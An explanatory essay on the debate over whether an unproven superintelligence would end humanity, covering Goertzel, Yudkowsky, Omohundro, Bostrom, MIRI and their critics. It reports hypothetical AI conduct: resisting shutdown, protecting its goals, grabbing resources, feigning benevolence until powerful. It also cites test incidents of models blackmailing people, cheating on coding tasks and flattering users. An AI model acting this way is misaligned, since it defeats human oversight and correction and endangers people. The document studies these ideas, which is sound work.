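# The "Scary Idea" of a runaway unfriendly superintelligence, and the arguments that it is a red herring

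## What the "Scary Idea" is and where the name comes from

The "Scary Idea" is the claim that anyone who builds an advanced artificial intelligence without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel coined the name in October 2010, in a blog post rejecting the claim. He attributed the claim to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that studied the dangers of machines smarter than people and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Critics treat the scenario as a red herring in at least three different senses.

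### Origin of the name

Goertzel knew SIAI from the inside. His company, Novamente LLC, worked toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. In 2008 SIAI and Novamente jointly gave seed money to OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that started from Novamente's code. Goertzel took the title of SIAI's Director of Research, but he writes in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) that OpenCog was the only research he directed there. After a change of leadership, SIAI decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. He also spoke at the institute's Singularity Summits. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the 2009 meeting he recalled a 2006 talk that put a "positive singularity" ten years away and said he now had seven left.

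In *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, published on October 10, 2010, Goertzel (2010) estimated that about 33 people, five years and $25 million would produce an "AGI toddler" that researchers could teach and study. He wanted to discuss funding, but many of his readers raised the danger that AGI would end the world. One was glad that the money was missing because nobody had yet solved the problem of Friendly AI, SIAI's term for an AI designed to keep its goals compatible with human welfare, ideally with a proof that it will do so. Another told him that AGI developers had to "get it exactly right for the very first time" or lose the future.

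A commenter who signed as nick012000 argued that even if Goertzel were 99.9 percent sure his system was safe, the remaining 0.1 percent chance of killing six billion people would amount to six million expected deaths, not counting the special badness of extinction. The commenter concluded that going ahead would be "the moral equivalent of committing the Holocaust". Joel Pitt, an OpenCog developer, replied that about 50 million people already die every year, so by the same calculation an AI that prevented half of those deaths would save far more people than it was expected to kill. Goertzel objected instead that SIAI's supporters kept promising him an argument that an unproven AGI was at least 99 percent certain to kill everyone, but when he pressed them for it, they told him only that he could not be sure it wouldn't.

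The hostile commenters prompted him to publish his post about the Scary Idea on October 29. He later made clear that they were SIAI's enthusiasts, not its principals.

### What the claim says

Goertzel worded the idea twice. The rough version, which has no conditions, is that if he or anyone else trying to build advanced AGI succeeds, they will very likely cause "an involuntary end to the human race". The fuller version, which is the one that matters, is that "progressing toward advanced AGI without a design for 'provably non-dangerous AGI'", or for something closely analogous, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

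"Involuntary" probably reflects Goertzel's own hopes, since he would like to become something more than human and objects only to forcing that on anyone. He pointed out himself that "provably" is harder to pin down. A mathematical proof applies to the physical world only through assumptions, so he suggested that "provably" safe could mean safe according to a mathematical argument plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He didn't say who that party would be. "Highly likely" becomes "almost sure to kill us all" later in the same post, and arguing for a 70 percent chance is very different from arguing for a 99 percent chance.

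Goertzel accepts the weaker claim that AGI is an existential risk, in the sense that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity, and he says the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI. But pointing out that something scary could happen, he writes, "is a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely".

In live argument, people shifted from one claim to the other. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel recalls a 2010 class at Rutgers University where Anna Salamon of SIAI told students that a superhuman AGI without a careful basis in Friendliness theory was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she first argued from minds picked at random, and he answered that nobody proposed to build a random mind. By his account, she then fell back on the point that the risk was not zero and the stakes were enormous.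 Goertzel had never disputed that point, which may be a good reason for caution.

The strong claim was a real view at SIAI, though its name and wording come from Goertzel, an opponent. SIAI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, said in the same dialogue that the Scary Idea was commonly held at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. Readers of LessWrong, the forum where many of SIAI's supporters met, said similar things in the thread *Ben Goertzel* (2010). One found Goertzel's four-premise reconstruction "completely congruent" with what people wrote there. When another asked for a single document that set out the argument, the nearest candidate was a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, but a reader who went through its 44 pages did not find the argument in it. Yudkowsky's own remarks also fit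 the view. In a conversation about MIRI's strategy that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, he doubted that anyone could rescue "a random AGI project" that was "about to destroy the world" by handing it safety results at the last moment. He thought the developers would have needed to be concerned about safety from the ground up.

### The basic concepts

Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as playing chess, while AGI has no such limit. A superintelligence would be far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. SIAI worries that AGI could become superintelligent through an intelligence explosion, or hard takeoff, in which an AI improves its own design, the improved version is better at improving designs, and its ability rises sharply before anyone can react. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this idea, nicknamed "foom", in a long series of blog posts in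 late 2008. The book that collects their exchange is more than 700 pages long.

An "unfriendly" AI is one that lacks the property of Friendliness, whether or not it is hostile. The worry is about a very capable system whose goal takes no account of people. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, insists that no serious AI expert worries about an "evil" superintelligence.

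Theorists make this precise by writing the goal as a utility function, a rule U that gives every possible state of the world a number. For each available action *a*, the system estimates how probable each outcome *s* would be and computes the expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

The sum covers all the outcomes, and the system takes the action with the highest total. An action with an even chance of scoring 100 or 0 has an expected utility of 50, so the system takes it over an action that is certain to score 40.

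Anything the programmers leave out of U has no weight in the sum. Wolchover (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, compares a powerful AI to a genie and gives the example of the wish "make my home eco-friendly". If a programmer turns that wish into a function that simply counts energy use as negative, the best-scoring action is to cut off the power in January, including the heating, because the function leaves out the residents' comfort.

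Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued over a more extreme case, a superintelligent machine whose utility is highest when every molecule has the shape of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought the machine was unlikely to change its own utility function, because it would judge the change by the function it already has, and a future without that goal would contain fewer Mickey Mouses. Goertzel's intuition was that nobody could build a machine that was both that intelligent and fixed on such a stupid goal, but he admitted he had no rigorous argument for this.

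### Logic-based AI and neural networks

Whether a real AI would contain anything like U depends on how people build it. A logic-based AI represents the world in explicit statements and uses rules to derive conclusions from them. For example, from "every whale is a mammal" and "this animal is a whale" it derives "this animal is a mammal". In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) specifies this kind of AI more fully and calls it Canonical Logical AI. Each symbol stands for an identifiable thing in the world, symbols combine into propositions, every proposition has a degree of truth, and the rules preserve truth from step to step. A separate component holds the goals, breaks them into subgoals and maximizes expected utility. In principle, an engineer could open the machine and read its goals.

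A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training gradually adjusts these strengths until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. What the network learns is spread across the connections, and a single connection usually means nothing by itself. Loosemore's preferred design, which he calls Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, belongs to the same broad family. Its units settle together into a state that satisfies many weak constraints as well as possible, and explicit calculation of utility plays no pivotal part. He counted the human population, about seven billion people, as working examples of this type, and found no working example of a logic-based machine at human level.

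Both sides of the 2010 dispute had in mind something other than a plain neural network. Muehlhauser said that to get the most accurate model of reality, he would build computable approximations of two mathematical ideals, Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory. Solomonoff induction predicts by considering every computable explanation of the data and giving the shorter ones more weight. Bayesian decision theory combines probabilities with a utility function, as in the formula above. Goertzel expected a hybrid like OpenCog, which combined a probabilistic logic engine with automated program learning and other methods. OpenCog's developers expected some of its nodes to match concepts people could name and others to emerge as the system ran.

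Engineers in fact built large neural networks, which they train on huge amounts of text and other data and then adjust with further training. The training uses a formula that scores the network's outputs, but the finished network does not look up that formula before it acts. It therefore lacks the written goal that many of the early examples relied on, so there is no such goal to check line by line. The fear never depended wholly on logic-based designs, however. One of Yudkowsky's best-known examples, which Loosemore quotes to attack it, starts from a neural network that has learned to recognize smiling faces.

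### Three meanings of "red herring"

For Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College in New York, the scenario is incoherent. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its own reasoning can fail, he argues, and so could not cling to a plan that its makers tell it is a mistake. He finds the whole class of doomsday scenarios "logically incoherent at such a fundamental level" that people can dismiss them. (His paper does contain the words "red herring", but he uses them of anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into machines.)

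Other critics think the scenario could happen but probably won't. Goertzel is one of them, though he declines to put odds on a hard takeoff. Another is the economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote on Econlib (2016) that AI not being automatically nice is "a flimsy reason to worry", because no creature or group is automatically nice. Caplan finds it plausible that some AIs will be dangerous, but only because many governments will deliberately make them so, and these AIs scare him no more than the governments themselves do.

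The remaining objection is that the scenario, whatever its probability, draws attention away from things that matter more. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey critical of the skeptics, collects such objections under the heading "Something Else Takes Priority" and reports that the AI researcher Andrew Ng puts immediate and more clearly defined problems first. Goertzel partly shares this view. He was "a lot more worried about nasty humans" using early AGIs for mass destruction, and he thought the Scary Idea would do harm if more people believed it, because that would hold back a technology that could cure diseases.

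An answer to one of these critics may not answer the others. A coherent description of a superintelligence with a terrible goal would refute Loosemore's argument but not Goertzel's. Good evidence about how likely the scenario is would bear on Goertzel's and Caplan's arguments, but it would not settle whether the scenario is a distraction, because someone can give it a one-in-ten chance and still believe that another year of work on misuse would save more lives. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety is not an either-or choice and that many technical problems matter for both present and future systems. That is a fair answer where the work overlaps, but researchers still have to choose where it doesn't.

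### Two senses of "unpredictable"

Goertzel and Loosemore both appeal to unpredictability, but they mean different things by it. Goertzel means that the machine's makers can't fully predict it. He suspects that high general intelligence on affordable hardware requires "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability", and he uses this to argue against demanding a proof. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, likewise think a guarantee of friendliness is unlikely and accept "a certain irreducible uncertainty". Someone who believes the Scary Idea could agree with all of this and become more frightened as a result.

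Loosemore's argument depends on the world being unpredictable to the machine. The machine's abstract concepts will fit the world only loosely, its probabilities will contain errors, and it will have to stop its searches before they are complete. Loosemore concludes that any such machine will sometimes be wrong and will be able to know this.

Whether people can predict a system is a separate question from whether the system can predict its environment. Programmers who build a strong chess program usually cannot say which move it will make next, yet the program faces a board with fixed rules and nothing hidden. Anyone can say what a thermostat will do at 60 degrees, but it cannot forecast the weather. The chess programmers can also say with some confidence that their program will beat them. Being unable to predict its moves gives them no reason to expect it to blunder, and the same holds for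 an AGI whose behavior nobody can foresee.

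## The case that an unproven superintelligence would probably end humanity

Goertzel found no clear written argument for the Scary Idea, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics, so he put one together himself. In his 2010 post, which the think tank IEET republished, he lists four beliefs that seemed to lie behind the idea:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
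2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift until it had little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from a design nobody has proved Friendly will very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

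### How the premises combine

Goertzel combines the beliefs into the argument that an advanced AGI built without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff. The takeoff would then probably produce a superhuman system that doesn't keep people around, because the vast majority of possible designs fit human values too poorly to do so. He grants that the argument makes sense if one accepts its premises.

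The claims about random minds and fragile values are reasons to expect a takeoff to end badly, so multiplying all four premises together would count the same doubt more than once. The chain needs three events: a hard takeoff happens (T), people fail to stop it (F), and the resulting system has no regard for human survival (N). The probability of extinction by this route is

P(T) × P(F | T) × P(N | T and F)

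where the vertical bar means "given that". Goertzel attached no probabilities to any of this. The numbers below are invented, to show how much the answer depends on them.

| | Hard takeoff | People fail to stop it | No regard for human survival | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced reader | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Worried reader | 70% | 80% | 60% | 34% |
| Doubtful reader | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3% |

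All of these readers think every step is possible, but only the convinced one gets a result close to the Scary Idea. If the three probabilities are equal, each must be about 96.5 percent for their product to reach 90 percent. But the product covers only one route to extinction. An AI that grew slowly could also end in disaster, so a reader who doubts the takeoff can't treat 3 percent as the total risk.

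### Building a mind without understanding it

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, contains the best-known defense of the claim about random minds. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) asks readers to imagine a map of all possible minds. Humans fill a tiny circle in one corner, and all biological life fills a slightly larger one. AI designers could land anywhere else on the map, and two of their designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

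He argues that people overlook this because every powerful intelligence they have met was human, and humans are very much alike. His example is the old science fiction magazine cover showing a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress, drawn by an artist who never asked why an insect would find her attractive.

Goertzel objected that nobody proposes to build a random mind, but the argument in Yudkowsky's chapter does not depend on random choice. Civil engineers can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons because they choose a design they understand. Alchemists also had a definite aim, but they could not explain why their recipe should produce gold. Yudkowsky feared that AGI would come from researchers who piled up algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding the whole, and who simply expected the result to be friendly, even though few possible designs would be friendly and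 they could not tell which.

This removes any presumption that an AI will be friendly, but it doesn't show that the AI will be dangerous. Yudkowsky himself warns against that jump, which he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of them, without asking whether it would have a motive to bake them. His first real example is the argument that an AI could wipe out humanity and that therefore nobody should build one. The argument still needs a reason why goals unrelated to people would lead an AI to harm them.

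### From a harmless goal to a harmful plan

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied that reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argues that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Goertzel co-edited the proceedings of the first AGI conference, where the paper appeared. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explains the argument in ten minutes, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

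He starts from a system that chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, and he doesn't care whether engineers built it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Improving its own software would help the robot in every future game, so self-improvement is an unusually valuable action.
2. A careless change could alter the goal and spoil every future game. The robot therefore has reason to study itself closely and to state its goal explicitly, even if the programmers left it buried in the code.
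3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off by its own standards. A theorem in economics shows that an agent must act as if it maximized expected utility or else be open to this kind of loss, so the robot has reason to remove its inconsistencies when the cost is not too high.
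4. A robot with a different utility function would play less chess, so the robot protects the one it has.
5. A robot that is off plays no chess, so it resists being turned off.
6. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it tries to get more of them, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts on the way.

In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot would also benefit from money, which it could use to buy chess books and hire tutors, and from having copies of itself in many places, so that losing one would matter less. Omohundro doubted that simple prohibitions would help. If programmers gave the robot an aversion to changing its own code, it could build another machine to do the forbidden computation.

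Omohundro allows exceptions. In a conflict, for example, an agent might gain by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and letting its opponent know, because this would deter an attack. But he regards the point about self-protection as almost trivial. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reports that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, while adults in his audiences stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

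The argument requires a system that has a goal about the future of the world and can foresee what happens to that goal if someone turns it off. An ordinary chess program doesn't qualify, because it compares only positions on a board, and being turned off is not one of them. The theorem doesn't imply that a system will have such a goal, because it requires only that choices be consistent. A robot that always preferred to obey an order to shut down would also meet that requirement.

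But an AI that does have such a goal can threaten people without any hostility. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), the Singularity Institute's short statement of its case, describes AIs that harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy because they have uses for it other than supporting human life. Such AIs might also pretend to be benevolent until they were powerful, since people would destroy them if they showed their aims too early.

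The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the general pattern instrumental convergence. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yudkowsky put both ideas to Bryan Caplan in 2016 and asked which of them he denied. Caplan wrote on Econlib that, apart from the point about niceness, the statement on orthogonality had too much jargon for him to say whether he agreed.

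### The Golem Genie

Even careful developers need to know which goals to give a superintelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) illustrate this difficulty with a genie that will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then permanently enforce throughout the universe. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told. It has "superpower", meaning it achieves its goals by extremely efficient methods that nobody expects, and "literalness", meaning it recognizes only precise rules and values and has no common sense to moderate them.

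Muehlhauser and Helm then consider what the genie would do under the main moral theories. If it has to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the best possible experience. If it has to minimize suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If it has to satisfy people's desires, which are inconsistent and conflict with one another, it could satisfy them more fully by rewiring everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground. A rule such as "Never harm a human" gives no guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, harms somebody.

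These cases show quite convincingly that human values are complex. They are weaker evidence that values are fragile, meaning that a near miss would be as bad as a complete miss. In each case, the genie receives a theory based on one thing people care about and pursues that thing without limit, so none shows what would happen if the theory were mostly right. The argument for fragility comes from the mathematics of maximizing, which implies that a powerful maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the slightest gain in something it includes.

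This holds only for a machine that works that way. Muehlhauser and Helm say in a footnote that they mean a future AI with a utility function over states of the world. They exclude the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which only tried to maximize expected reward and might have done so by tampering with their own reward signals. Loosemore attacks the assumption of literalness.

Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Singularity Institute pointed out that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that an AI may have to learn values by observing and questioning people, rather than from a better list, and they expected this to be very hard. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* calls wiping out the human species the "easier problem", because researchers could do it by finding a few methods that work and tacking them together into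 something that improves itself.

### Why the takeoff might be fast and hard to stop

Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledge that diminishing returns could work against a hard takeoff, since a self-improving AI may find the easiest improvements first. Bostrom models these opposing effects with a simple growth equation, in which the rate of improvement depends on the effort applied and on recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the system smarter.

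The institute gave two reasons to expect rapid growth. It thought software was the bottleneck, so by the time someone wrote the right program there might be plenty of hardware to run many copies at high speed. It also saw no reason for progress to stop near the human level, because humans are probably the first and "possibly dumbest" species able to produce a technological civilization. It concluded cautiously that the first AI with humanlike research ability "might be able to" reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers had adequate safety measures.

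Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how hard a superintelligence would be to stop because the word "intelligence" makes them think of Einstein compared with other people. He argues that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that runs from amoebas to humans. To the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that intelligence produced guns. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom similarly observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, though he adds that people have the advantage of building the machine.

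In his 2010 post, Goertzel named Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Ray Kurzweil among the thinkers who knew the institute's views well and did not accept the Scary Idea. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), an essay on Bostrom's book and two other works, summarizes Bostrom as arguing that advanced AI is potentially a major existential risk. By this account, Bostrom wanted heavy regulation and perhaps a small set of government-approved researchers. This position is far from Goertzel's own, but it is weaker than the claim that an unproven AGI is almost sure to kill everyone.

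### Why ask for a proof?

The demand for a proof comes from self-modification. An AI that rewrites itself might make a million changes to its code, one after the other, and Yudkowsky and colleagues note that none of them can be allowed to have catastrophic effects. Suppose that each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal. The chance that the goal survives all of them is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

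so even a very reliable process would probably fail. Yudkowsky's model is the way engineers check a computer chip with 155 million transistors, which they cannot patch after they have made it. They guide a program through a formal proof that the design is correct, and a simple verifier checks every step. A proof with ten billion steps is then as trustworthy as one with ten.

The guarantee would cover what the AI is trying to do, but not whether it succeeds. Inspecting Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not have proved that it would win the match, but might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. This partly answers Goertzel's complaint that "provably" has no clear meaning.

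Yudkowsky and colleagues also expect most goals to be stable once a system can predict the effects of changing itself, much as Muehlhauser expected of the Mickey Mouse machine. Their example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. An AI with a bad goal would protect that goal in the same way.

The arithmetic above assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. An AI that compared each new version with a saved copy could catch many of its mistakes. A proof that the AI's goal never changes would also leave a large danger, because it would preserve a badly chosen goal forever. Yudkowsky distinguishes technical failure, in which the code does not do what its programmers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which they build the wrong thing. Such a proof guards against only technical failure.

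The lack of a proof also does not show that a design will fail. In its 2010 statement, the institute said that it did not see its job as predicting whether the intelligence explosion would "go well or poorly", and that many designs that looked safe at first "could cause human extinction". It did not say there that they "very probably" would. The institute, now called MIRI, has since made that stronger claim in print.

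### The argument since 2025

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem*, a MIRI essay from the same year whose main author is Rob Bensinger, makes much the same case. It puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term.

The argument now begins with how companies train neural networks. MIRI describes these systems as "grown" rather than designed, because nobody chooses their goals directly or can reliably read them afterward.

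MIRI expects bad goals mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored only passing on genes, but people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led to good nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to leave AIs with similar substitute goals, which match what the developers wanted during training but diverge from it once the system is more capable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

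MIRI also addresses a question that Omohundro's argument leaves open, which is why an AI would have goals about the world at all. It argues that carrying out a long and difficult task is nearly the same thing as pursuing a goal, and that companies want AIs that can do such tasks. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which will change any plan when its opponent interferes but never stops playing to win. For a system that acts in the world with the same persistence, people who try to shut it down or retrain it are obstacles. MIRI doesn't think testing can establish that an AI is safe, because an AI that is too weak to take over may behave well for that reason alone, and its behavior is then little evidence of what it would do with real power.

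MIRI argues that people would lose to a superintelligence. It imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than ordinary humans, and so do roughly two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time, but it expects such a system to find ways to need fewer experiments.

Since 2010, training has replaced the random mind as the argument's source of alien goals, and the genie has become much less important. MIRI still thinks that choosing a good goal, which it calls outer alignment, is an unsolved problem. But it considers inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the system at all, more fundamental. It argues that developers are unlikely to cause a "be careful what you wish for" disaster because they are so far from being able to make a wish.

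The argument therefore no longer assumes a logic-based machine or a formally written goal, and it doesn't assume that the machine trusts all its own conclusions. MIRI expects a superintelligence to notice its mistakes. It cites a version of Claude that Anthropic altered in May 2024 so that it treated the Golden Gate Bridge as part of the answer to everything. Claude sometimes noticed the contradictions and tried to work around them. The chess engine Stockfish likewise drops a bad plan but keeps trying to win. A system can doubt its beliefs and methods and still keep a goal that its makers never intended.

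The argument still includes the instrumental goals, the gap in power and the feedback loop of self-improvement, though it would work without the feedback loop if human engineers built a superintelligence by themselves. But it depends on a "first critical try", meaning that developers will not get to correct their mistakes once a system is strong enough to defeat humanity.

MIRI has also changed its proposed remedy. In 2010 it wanted to develop Friendly AI and thought a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce. It now calls for a worldwide halt, at least until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely.

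MIRI does not derive its 90 percent figure from separate estimates of each step, and the alarmed experts it quotes give widely varying estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of extinction within 20 years at 10 percent and, on another occasion, put the risk above 50 percent. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe between 10 and 90 percent.

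### The objection that nobody can test it

Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the matter because they run the AI company Mechanize and, they say, critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. They complain that the book offers stories instead of evidence. The chapter on why AIs will have the wrong goals contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink, but "effectively zero empirical research".

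Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about existing AI systems, not for an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. When they wrote in November 2025, millions of people were using AIs every day in situations that training had not covered, and people rarely if ever caught one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that friendly behavior is weak evidence, because companies trained the models repeatedly until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could justify suspicion of anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

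The book's online appendix lists real incidents, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users excessively. It also lists the time xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think these incidents are what one would expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues point out that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all things humans do.

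A defender who signs as S.K. replied to the essay point by point on a forum. S.K. argues that the Grok episode followed from an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that almost no ordinary person given that instruction would play Hitler. S.K. also cites the fascination with spirals in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't look like any familiar human motive. Even if AI drives turn out to be human, S.K. finds little comfort in that, since humans have committed genocide. On the absence of plots, S.K. says that no known model could survive independently or take over, so a model would have gained nothing by trying.

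S.K.'s last point is reasonable. But if good behavior from weak systems is little evidence of what strong ones will do, then most of the available evidence cannot support a figure above 90 percent any more than a low one. The figure then depends on the theory, especially the comparison with evolution.

Barnett and colleagues dispute that comparison. Evolution can act only on genes, which don't record what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like the way a person learns. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree. S.K. replies that upbringing often fails, and gives sex outside marriage as an example. Neither comparison is precise enough to give a probability, but the point about genes weakens the inference from junk food to AI.

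Barnett and colleagues also reject the sharp line between "before" and "after". They point to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off but too weak to conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend time in the same middle range, where people can find and correct faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to raising unfriendly dragons, which will kill their keepers once grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows anything about raising dragons. A long middle period would help if the faults that appear during it resemble later ones, but it would help much less if the dangerous systems are those that have learned to behave well while people can still correct them.

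## Goertzel's case: gradual progress, unpredictable minds and learning by experiment

Goertzel has argued since 2010 that nobody knows enough to call advanced AGI deadly, though he does not claim it would be safe. He thinks people will learn more by building early systems and studying them than by waiting for a proof that may never come. He still holds most of this view, but he now expects there to be much less time to study those systems.

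### His verdict on the four premises

In the 2010 post that IEET republished, Goertzel calls the premise about random minds "reasonably plausible", though he isn't convinced of it. He wonders whether broad intelligence tends to bring empathy, since a mind that understood the world well enough might feel connected to it and be reluctant to crush other minds. He is no more sure of this than of the opposite.

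Goertzel is more skeptical of the claim that human values are fragile. He calls them "fairly robust" because they have changed throughout history, already take many forms and will, he expects, go on changing alongside AGI. But the past changes all happened in human beings, who have very similar brains, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to values in a machine that works differently.

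Part of this disagreement is about what would count as a loss. In his 2015 essay on Bostrom, Goertzel distinguishes goals for oneself, goals for the human race, and "Cosmist" goals, such as spreading life, joy and growth through the universe. Someone with Cosmist goals cares more about those things than about the details of present-day humanity, and could see human values change beyond recognition without considering it a loss. When Bostrom writes that in a fast takeoff the game could be lost before anyone notices, Goertzel asks what game he means. Goertzel views extinction differently, because he wants ordinary humans to be able to carry on if they wish.

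Goertzel gave no probability for a hard takeoff, but he considered it very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress toward that level to be fairly gradual. His plan relies heavily on this slow, visible progress, which would give researchers systems to study and time to study them.

Goertzel also had no strong sense of how a takeoff would turn out if it began from an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He thought the outcome would depend on many features of the system, which researchers would identify over years and decades of experiments. His uncertainty is a good reason to reject the claim that a bad outcome is nearly certain, but it doesn't show that one is unlikely.

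### Whether intelligence limits an AI's goals

His doubts about random minds grew into a long argument over orthogonality. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. Goertzel thought that the pi-calculating machine, once connected to the real world, would very likely end up with a less idiotic goal. He accepted that any intelligence might go with any goal in principle, but proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" that in the actual world a system's level of intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have.

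Goertzel had suggested how a system's goals might drift in his first dialogue with Muehlhauser, earlier that year. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real system would do much of its work through implicit processes that interact with the world, and these might carry it away from some goals and toward others. Muehlhauser replied, as he had about the Mickey Mouse machine, that a system has reason to keep its current goal. That is a good answer if the system chooses its changes deliberately, but the drift Goertzel describes is not deliberate. Such drift is still a problem because nothing steers it toward goals that suit people.

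Goertzel also rejects the inference that AIs would probably pursue certain instrumental goals because those goals would be useful. Bostrom says that certain instrumental goals would help with a "wide range" of final goals, but Goertzel says nobody knows whether that means 90 percent of them or 0.01 percent. He thinks Omohundro's drives would appear only if separate AIs competed for resources, as animals do. Muehlhauser denies that the argument requires competition, and Omohundro's chess robot seeks more resources even though it has no rival.

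Even among competing AI systems, Goertzel expects the winners to be those that build the most powerful successors they can, whether or not those successors share their identity or goals. If he is right, Omohundro is wrong that AI systems will try to preserve their goals, but people would have little reason to feel safer.

In October 2025, Goertzel answered Yudkowsky and Soares in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He says his answer reaches largely the same conclusion as his 2010 post, but he adds some evidence of a link between intelligence and compassion. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans extend their compassion further than most mammals do. He sees a limited version of the same link in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because training can influence how they behave.

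Neither example is very strong. Mammals feed and protect their young, so their warmth may come from parental care rather than intelligence, and a machine has no such history. The language models arguably count against him, because if developers can train equally capable models to behave differently, capability does not determine what a model values. The models do support his more modest point that people can teach values to a machine.

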